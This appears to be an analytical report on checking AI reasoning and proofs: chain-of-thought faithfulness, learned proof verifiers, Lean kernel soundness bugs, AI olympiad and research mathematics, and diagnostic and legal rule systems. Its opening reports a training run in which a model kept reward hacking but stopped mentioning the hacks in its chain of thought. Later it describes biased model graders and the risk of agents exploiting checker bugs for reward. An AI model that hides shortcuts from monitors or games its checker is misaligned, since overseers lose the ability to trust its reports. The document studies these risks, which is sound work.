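Even if every written step is valid, the steps may not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a colleague has left a note in Dana's file that reads "looks eligible". The model's answer might depend entirely on that note, while its chain of thought cites Dana's income, retirement and address. Here the derivation is valid and the conclusion is correct, but a similar note in the next file may be wrong, and the model may then give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Conversely, the chain of thought that reached $180 through two errors may describe exactly what the model did.

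Which property matters depends on how the answer will be used. A proof is good if its steps are valid, regardless of how the model found it. An official who wants to predict how a system will treat future applicants also needs to know what its answers depend on. One way to find out is to delete the note and see whether the answer changes.

Google reported a measurement of this second property in October 2026, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high grade in training by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. In a small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

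- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the chain of thought.
- Features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the chain of thought did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the chain of thought, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts out of its text, even though it kept taking them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

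The run was not part of any released model, and at its end the chain of thought still mentioned about 64% of the hacks. A mention was therefore still useful evidence of a shortcut, though not finding one had become much weaker evidence that the model had done the task properly.

Within the formal problem, a solver's recorded steps can be checked, and they are the reason for its conclusion. A separate program can check each line of Dana's six-step derivation, and the solver reports Eligible(dana) only after deriving it. If someone deletes LowIncome(dana), step 1 fails and the solver can no longer reach the conclusion, unless another derivation exists. The finished proof usually omits the dead ends of the search, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

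This assurance covers only the steps after the formal statements are written. If a language model wrote LowIncome(dana) because of the colleague's note, the solver's record shows that the statement was a premise, but not why the model wrote it.

### Models trained to check proofs

Most proofs are written in ordinary language, and experts cannot read all of them, so developers train models to check them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed attempts, which began with 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed.

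They then trained a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults and gives a score. It sees no reference solution. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before.

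Shao and colleagues used the verifier's scores as rewards to train a model to write proofs. The model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for identifying a fault than for falsely claiming the proof was correct. As the proofs improved, experts needed more time to label them, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on the faults it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or 1 if no fault was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all human ones, and in quality checks they agreed well with experts' judgements.

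For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts gave its proofs for the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, 118 of 120 points. When the system did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof. These results are strong evidence that learned checking works on competition problems.

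Repeated checks help most when their errors are independent. If each check has only a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent checks will all miss it about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). But if the verifier has never learned that a theorem needs a certain condition, all 64 checks can overlook that it is missing. The writer may have the same gap in knowledge, because one model did both the writing and the checking in these experiments.

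In later tests, general-purpose models still fell short of expert graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, producing 48 solutions that deserved anything from 0 to 7 points. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76, giving the same grade 58% of the time and grades within a point of each other 85% of the time. Models stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none did better than 0.53 without them.

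When the models graded wrongly, they often gave too many points. With the reference solution and scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many. Grading improved when a model first wrote a defence of every possible grade and then repeatedly rated how fair the defences were. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but it requires a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have. The sample is small, and both models have stronger successors that may grade better.

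*QEDBENCH* (2026) suggests one reason why model graders are generous. On university-level proofs, they often identified a fatal error but still gave substantial credit for the rest, while human experts rejected the proof. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 praised the structure of a proof that lacked a necessary assumption and gave it 0.9 out of 1. Model graders can also favour answers from certain models. In the 2025 USAMO study, o4-mini came closest to the human grades but gave answers from fellow OpenAI models 41% more points.

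The reason to trust a learned checker's verdict is how well its judgements have matched those of experts on earlier proofs. Lean's kernel tests whether each step follows from a fixed rule. This difference matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs of an open problem, one of which is right, and a learned checker accepts every right proof and 1% of wrong ones. It will accept the right proof and about ten wrong ones, so an accepted proof has about a 9% chance of being right. Training the model to satisfy the checker can make this worse, because it rewards proofs with flaws that the checker misses. A correct kernel would reject all 999 wrong proofs, if someone had first written them in Lean.

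## Mathematical proofs with and without machine checking

As models write more proofs, experts can read a smaller share of them, so it matters more who or what checks the rest. Mathematics has the best record of both machine and human checking, because AI systems have written machine-checkable proofs in Lean and proofs in ordinary prose for the same kind of problem. The record starts with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

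### Formal proofs at the olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, pairs a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine applies its rules to the facts of a geometry problem until nothing new follows. If it hasn't reached the goal, the language model adds a new point to the diagram and the engine resumes. This repeats until the engine reaches the goal or runs out of time.

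Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. An engine that works by comparing triangles can't proceed, because there is only one triangle. The model proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC. Now ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = CD and the shared side AD), so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal. A useless point wastes time, but as long as the point exists, it can't lead to a false conclusion, because the engine derives every statement in the proof.

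The engine also supplied the training data. DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine work out what followed, and picked out proofs that needed a point the theorem itself didn't mention. The model learned from these proofs which points tend to help. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, while its engine alone solved 14.

AlphaProof, the company's system for other branches of mathematics, searches for proofs in Lean. At each stage, Lean shows what is left to prove. To show that n(n + 1) is always even, for example, a network might propose treating even and odd n separately. Lean checks that this step is allowed and returns two smaller goals. The network then proposes steps for those, and the search focuses mostly on the lines that look most promising. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. AlphaProof learned by trial and error, with a reward whenever Lean accepted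 a proof. For the hardest problems, it also trained on variations before returning to the original.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result did not test whether a system could translate them faithfully. Some proofs took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

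### Gold medals for proofs in prose

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. Each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, within the contestants' time limit. The official markers graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Only months earlier, expert graders had given leading models low marks for their proofs on the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

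AI systems earned their first perfect scores at the maths Olympiad in July 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, earned all 42 points and was the lightest model in its family. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system, Celia, according to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. RedNote stated that the rules banned human help and that the organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

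An investor, Deedy Das, also gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. His test was unofficial, so it is weaker evidence than the organisers' grades, but it suggests that RedNote and Huawei were not exceptional.

Systems that write proofs in prose have overtaken formal search at the mathematical olympiad, but the comparison was not controlled, because the formal systems from 2024 were older and used less capable models. Olympiad problems also suit prose proofs unusually well. Unlike open problems, each has a known solution and a marking scheme, and markers need to read only six proofs per contestant.

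### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the papers and a procedure for revising them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

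Some of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code and others with prose alone. That makes the release look like a natural experiment on what checking adds, and the first result favoured Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers in less than 24 hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the cause was a sign error and that none of the three papers had Lean code.

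The number of papers with code depends on what one counts. Buzzard puts the share with some Lean code at around 45%, but he also mentions 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% of 722. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalised among the 719 papers left after the withdrawals.

| Count | Number | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with some Lean code (Buzzard) | about 325 | 45% of 722 |
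| Main results formalised (OpenAI) | 300 | 42% of 719 |
| Theorems with Lean code (Buzzard) | 290 | 40% of 722 |
| Theorems whose code states the paper's main result (Buzzard) | about 252 | 35% of 722 |

The first and third rows probably differ because papers and theorems are different units. There are almost two papers per problem, and some papers may share code or have code only for a minor result. Leech and colleagues also give 42% as a share of the problems, but that figure seems to come from OpenAI's count of papers, since 42% of 372 would be only 156.

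The last row matters most to a reader, because for about 38 of the 290 theorems the Lean code contains neither a statement nor a proof of the paper's main result. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is not the conjecture but the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalisations were finished. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been machine-checked.

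Even where the code states the main result, it may not follow the paper. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experienced Lean users, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the paired versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways". Bastounis and colleagues found the same problem in OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof.

### Why the withdrawals are weak evidence

Three papers without Lean code were withdrawn and none with it, but three withdrawals are too few to show whether Lean made a difference. If it made none, three independent errors would all fall among the 55% of papers without code about 17% of the time (0.55³). These errors were probably not independent. If one sign error caused all three withdrawals, they amount to a single event, which had a 55% chance of occurring in that group.

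The two groups also differ in more than the code. A result is easier to formalise if Mathlib already contains the concepts it uses, and a result about familiar concepts may also be easier to get right in prose. An attempt to write the Lean code may also fail because the proof is wrong, and any such papers that OpenAI published would be in the group without code. This sorting would be a real benefit of checking, but it would make papers without code look worse than a random sample of prose proofs.

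Finally, the count of three includes only the errors that somebody has noticed. Roughly 400 papers have no Lean code, and many of them are hard to read even for specialists. If readers have found only one in ten of the serious errors, about 30 papers are wrong. Fourteen other papers have needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without Lean code may contain mistakes.

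A fairer test would pick papers without code at random, try to formalise them, and count how many fail because of a real error. Nobody appears to have done this yet. The Lean proofs also still need some checking. Buzzard wrote in November that for many of them nobody had systematically compared the formal statement with the paper's, though he had no reason to expect failures.

### Bugs in the kernel

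A Lean proof is only as trustworthy as the kernel, the program that checks it. In the summer of 2026, people found several soundness bugs in the kernel. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of something false, and any statement can then be proved from that falsehood.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1. Kumar's proof that some number never reaches 1 was invalid, but it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

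*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains what went wrong. When the kernel checks a certain kind of nested definition, it first builds an auxiliary version. A parameter that the definition never used dropped out of that version, so the kernel didn't check what had been put there. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the bad entry, but the proof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

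The checker nanoda did examine that parameter, but an unrelated bug in nanoda let through the part of the proof that Lean's kernel never checked. Bailey's project had already fixed nanoda, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. The Lean team published its own fix one hour after receiving a report.

Two independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, because the same bad proof rarely passes both. They protect less well when a person or model searches for a bad proof that passes both, because the searcher needs only one usable bug in each checker and can keep trying.

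More bugs were found in the same weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one that a malicious program could exploit while running alongside the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found others using a model specialised in cybersecurity. The August list of fixes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) includes five soundness bugs and one possible one. Three of the five did not affect users of comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. Comparator couldn't stop the other two, one of which was the Collatz bug. The developers therefore urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean, in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

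Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that Lean's kernel contains too many built-in rules, including those for the nested definitions that Kumar's proof exploited. Isabelle derives the corresponding definitions outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms. This takes far more work, but a mistake there cannot make the system accept a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though he thinks it has had fewer than some of its competitors.

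He also doubts that independent checkers help, since he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens that point, because nanoda caught all the bugs that Selsam found. Still, people went looking for these bugs, and nanoda has yet to catch a false theorem that someone had already accepted in good faith.

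### Checkers with their own proofs

Fixing bugs and adding checkers lowers the risk of error but doesn't show how much risk remains. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). In his first attempt, begun in July, the checker justified every step in set theory as it ran. This worked on a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

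The later work produced con-leche, a checker written in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and the proof about it, under Breitner's close supervision. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof guarantees that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be read together as statements about sets so that every theorem is true. A statement such as 0 = 1 is false on any such reading, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. Unlike an ordinary soundness proof, this proof also covers the program that applies the rules.

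The guarantee has limits, and de Moura lists most of them. It assumes that the set theory behind the proof is free of contradictions. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel also checked the proof about con-leche, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. The mistake would have to trigger that bug, which is unlikely unless someone planned it.

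The compiler might also turn a correct program into a faulty one. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two programs rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now includes both, and a single command runs a proof through all its bundled checkers. Checking Mathlib's 2.5 million lines takes con-leche about 100 seconds, so users get its guarantee with almost no loss of speed.

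Part of the motivation was a fear that AI agents told to prove something difficult might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner reports that he has seen no agent do this unless asked. But the precaution is reasonable, because a model trained with Lean's acceptance as its reward would be rewarded as much for exploiting a bug as for a real proof.

### Four questions about the Riemann hypothesis

These checkers soon had a much bigger proof to examine. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable complex numbers s is the sum

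ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

and which mathematicians extend to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would say a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had made it with Claude over months of guided work, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that no paper accompanied the proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

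Eight days earlier, Buzzard's Xena post had listed four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. Lean users applied them over the following day and published the answers in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

**Is the formal statement right?** The proof uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The definition is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. It excludes 1 because a Lean function must have a value everywhere, and the value of ζ at 1 is an arbitrary convention.

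Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at first but is false in Lean. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Few theorems are this easy to check, and such mistakes are harder to spot in longer statements. Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Reading the theorem's formal statement properly means going through about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

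He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that those definitions are right. This argument is more persuasive for a classification than for most theorems, because if the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the list would probably be missing a group and the theorem would be false. An error that made the theorem weaker could still go unnoticed.

Few people have a computer that can compile a library this large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files without an error on the day of the release. By the next day,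 dozens of people had done the same and obtained identical proof files.

A theorem named riemannHypothesis might prove something trivial, because a library can redefine a familiar term or add a convenient axiom. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib, states the Riemann Hypothesis and leaves the proof blank. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly this statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matches the official one byte for byte.

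**Is the kernel sound?** After the summer's bugs, nobody wanted to rely on a single program. The checkers read an exported copy of the finished proof, a 62-gigabyte file with no executable code, so malicious code hidden in the library could not interfere with them. The table combines Sutherland's results with the joint statement from the next day.

| Checker | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The one with the summer's bugs, since fixed | Accepted |
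| nanoda | Written independently in Rust | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Has a proof of its own soundness | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust version of con-leche | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Closely follows the official kernel | Accepted |

Sutherland ran lean4lean on the compiled files instead of the exported copy. Five files exceeded the checker's step limit and passed once he raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Both reported this limitation, and newer versions accepted the whole proof.

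Claude found the proof and wrote the checker con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker or if Sutherland had been the only person to run one. But Bailey wrote another checker, nanoda, Lean's official kernel had to accept the proof about con-leche, and many people repeated the checks on their own machines.

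A neural model found this proof, and symbolic programs verified it. AlphaGeometry divides the work in the same way, but on a much smaller scale. Because of this division, confidence in the theorem doesn't depend on how often Claude makes mistakes. The proof is 17 million lines long. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, an unchecked proof of that length would be free of errors about once in 24 million attempts. People still had to judge one short statement and the definitions it uses.

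### A human draft on the same day

On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger version of the same conjecture. Masullo had written it without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year, and his colleague Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months, according to Torres. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of different AI models.

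Anyone with a big enough computer could check Alpöge's proof within a day, and every checker gave the same verdict. The reports about Masullo's draft come from language models, which can report gaps that don't exist as well as real ones. Someone who understands the argument therefore has to decide whether each reported problem is real and, if so, whether Masullo can repair it. Even if every report turned out to be mistaken, the draft could still be wrong.

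Within hours, readers using AI models raised problems in a draft that an expert had been reading for months. This suggests that learned checkers are already useful as a quick first filter for proofs that exist only in prose, since human readers can use their reports to decide where to look. But this was a single early draft, released in a hurry, so it can't show how human proofs compare with AI proofs in general.

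### Reliable proofs that nobody has read

A long proof can be hard to trust, as Thomas Hales found with the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. In 1998 he announced a proof that relied heavily on computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain that it was right. Hales then led a project to formalise it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 years of human labour for some 500,000 lines. By comparison, Claude wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

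Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On that view, a machine-checked proof has most of its value before anyone understands it, because engineers and other mathematicians can rely on the theorem straight away. He responds to worries about Lean's unfamiliar foundations by pointing out that logicians have shown how to translate between set theory and the kind of type theory Lean uses. Given some extra assumptions about very large sets, a contradiction in one would therefore imply a contradiction in the other.

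Torres reports that Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician, ranked three AI-assisted proofs announced on 20 November by a different quality, how "digested" they were. A readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluids can blow up came first, followed by a readable but incomplete Navier–Stokes proof, and then Alpöge's proof, which people can't read. A ranking by reliability would be almost the reverse, because Alpöge's proof is the one that several independent programs have checked.

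Because the argument has no written version, nobody can mistake Alpöge's code for confirmation of a paper that argues differently, which was a risk with Navier–Stokes. But somebody still has to extract the ideas from the code. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling it to take years.

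In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes that he believes results that have passed Lean, but that this is essentially an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem until he has tried to doubt the argument and failed. This is hard to fault as a standard for personal understanding, but as a standard for what to rely on, it would also exclude most published mathematics, because nobody has personally checked more than a small part of it.

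Avigad and colleagues raise the more practical concern that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so Claude's 13 million lines added little, and Buzzard is continuing with his own formalisation of a more modern proof. For an open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, a formal proof would be valuable just for settling the question. The intermediate lemmas are harder to use. The kernel has checked every lemma in Alpöge's 17 million lines, but people have vetted only the final statement, so a mathematician who wants to borrow a lemma first has to find out what its definitions mean.

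## Evidence from medicine, law and business rules

Mathematicians define their terms before they prove anything, but doctors, judges and benefits officials apply rules written for human readers to facts from letters, notes and conversations. On puzzles, a solver helped most when the text contained all the information needed and finding the answer took a long search. Cases in a clinic or a benefits office often need only a short derivation, and the hard part is establishing the facts and deciding what the rule's wording covers.

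### An expert system and two language models

DXplain is a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It holds more than 2,680 disease profiles, more than 6,100 clinical findings and hundreds of thousands of data points that link them. A doctor enters a patient's findings, and the program ranks the diseases that could explain them. Its knowledge is explicit, and clicking on any diagnosis shows the findings that support it. But the links are weights, not rules of inference. Fever makes malaria more likely without implying it, so DXplain can reach a wrong diagnosis from true findings, and soundness doesn't apply.

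*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. The team found no published version of the cases, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each system listed 25 diagnoses for each case. The table shows how often the right diagnosis appeared in the list, and how often it was in the first five.

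| | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| Listed, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| In first five, without laboratory results | 28% | 19% | 28% |
| In first five, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

None of the differences between DXplain and the models was statistically significant. DXplain led ChatGPT-4 by three cases when laboratory results were included. Both models date from early 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

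The language models read the case as written, but DXplain needed eight people to prepare its input. Six doctors marked the findings in the case texts, three to a case, and two researchers took the findings that at least two doctors had marked and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary. The doctors were consistent in this formalisation by hand when they only had to find the facts. In a sample of cases, all three marked 91% of the findings. When they had to pick out the findings relevant to a diagnosis, all three agreed on only 20%, and half of the findings chosen were picked by only one doctor. The selection made some difference to the result. With laboratory data, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 26 cases when it received every finding and in 23 when it received only the relevant ones.

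DXplain did not list the right diagnosis in nine of the 36 cases, although its knowledge base contained all 36 diseases. Some failures came from the knowledge base. The profile of one blood disorder, cryoglobulinaemia, lacked an abnormal protein that the patient had. For aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, the program counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. Other failures came from the facts about the patient. Some patients had a rare disease but only vague signs such as fever and chills, and DXplain favours common diseases when the evidence is that weak.

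The systems tended to miss different cases. Counting every version of the input, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 27 cases and ChatGPT-4 in 24, while at least one of them listed it in 31. A combined list is longer and so has more chances to include the right diagnosis, but Feldman and colleagues reasonably suggest using each system's list to question the other's. They also report preliminary work in which a language model extracts the findings and maps them to DXplain's vocabulary, which would replace most of the hand preparation.

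The models' ranking of diagnoses is less certain than their overall hit rate. Feldman and colleagues cite a separate study by Rutledge in which GPT-4 put the right diagnosis in its first six in 61% of the same cases. They treat this as a match for their own 64%, but that figure is for a list of 25. Their 36% for the first five is a closer comparison, so the order of the list may depend heavily on how the model is prompted.

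### Microsoft's simulated consultations

In October 2026 Microsoft published a much larger diagnostic study in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3% of 325 emergency department cases, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). Generalist physicians averaged 36.1% on the hard cases when they could consult textbooks and online references, and 46.8% on the emergency department cases. Without those references, physicians scored 22% on the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

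*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test in detail. A case opens with a summary of two or three sentences, for example about a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and respiratory failure. The physician or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies objected to eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

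A second language model graded the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least four, meaning the patient's treatment would remain largely unchanged. In-house physicians graded 112 of the same answers and disagreed with the model's pass or fail decision on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. If the grading in the *Science* study was similar, grading errors cannot explain a lead of 47 points.

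MAI-DxO uses end-to-end generation within a fixed routine, with no solver to derive the diagnosis. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. In the 2025 version, the routine mainly saved money. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly by itself and 79.9% as the panel, but the simulated visits and tests cost $2,397 per case with the panel, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone. A more expensive configuration reached 85.5%.

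The study compared the system with individual generalists, who in practice could consult a specialist, and it did not measure patient outcomes. The Gatekeeper also answers every question immediately and in clinical language, unlike real patients. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Other tests have found smaller leads. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes one in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete but did poorly at the start of a case, when there was little information. The newest models in that study included GPT-5 and Grok 4, so later ones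 may do better.

These results are not enough to rank DXplain against MAI-DxO. DXplain included the right diagnosis among 25 suggestions in 72% of cases, after doctors had extracted the findings from a complete case description. MAI-DxO chose its own questions and gave a single diagnosis, which was right in 83% of cases. The cases and graders also differed. A fair comparison would run DXplain on Microsoft's cases, with a language model asking the questions and entering the findings.

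### One clause as executable rules

Statutes look more promising for a solver than medical diagnosis does, because they contain real rules with conditions and consequences. An invented example from a city's benefit regulations is "A claimant who does not report a change of income within 28 days must pay a penalty of $50, unless the claimant has a reasonable excuse."

A programmer first lists what the clause depends on, which is the date of the change, the date of the report and whether there was a reasonable excuse. The clause then becomes two rules:

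- Late(x) if reportDate(x) − changeDate(x) > 28
- Penalty(x, $50) if Late(x) and not ReasonableExcuse(x)

Suppose Dana's pension rises on 1 March and Dana reports it on 29 March. The difference is 28 days, so no penalty is due. But if the day of the change counts as day one, 29 March is day 29 and Dana is late. The clause doesn't specify which count applies, though a general statute on how to count time limits may. The programmer also has to find out whether income "changes" when the pension office announces the rise or when it pays the money.

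The first rule also fails to cover claimants who never report. They have no report date, so the program cannot do the subtraction and never derives Late(x). Under this translation, a claimant who reports on day 29 pays a penalty, but one who never reports does not. Fixing this requires another rule that makes a claimant late once 28 days have passed without a report.

Rules containing "unless" raise the problem of missing information again. If nobody has entered an excuse, a Prolog program imposes the penalty, while a classical solver reaches no conclusion about it. In law, this is a question of who bears the burden of proof, and Prolog's convention matches the law only if the person claiming the excuse has to prove it.

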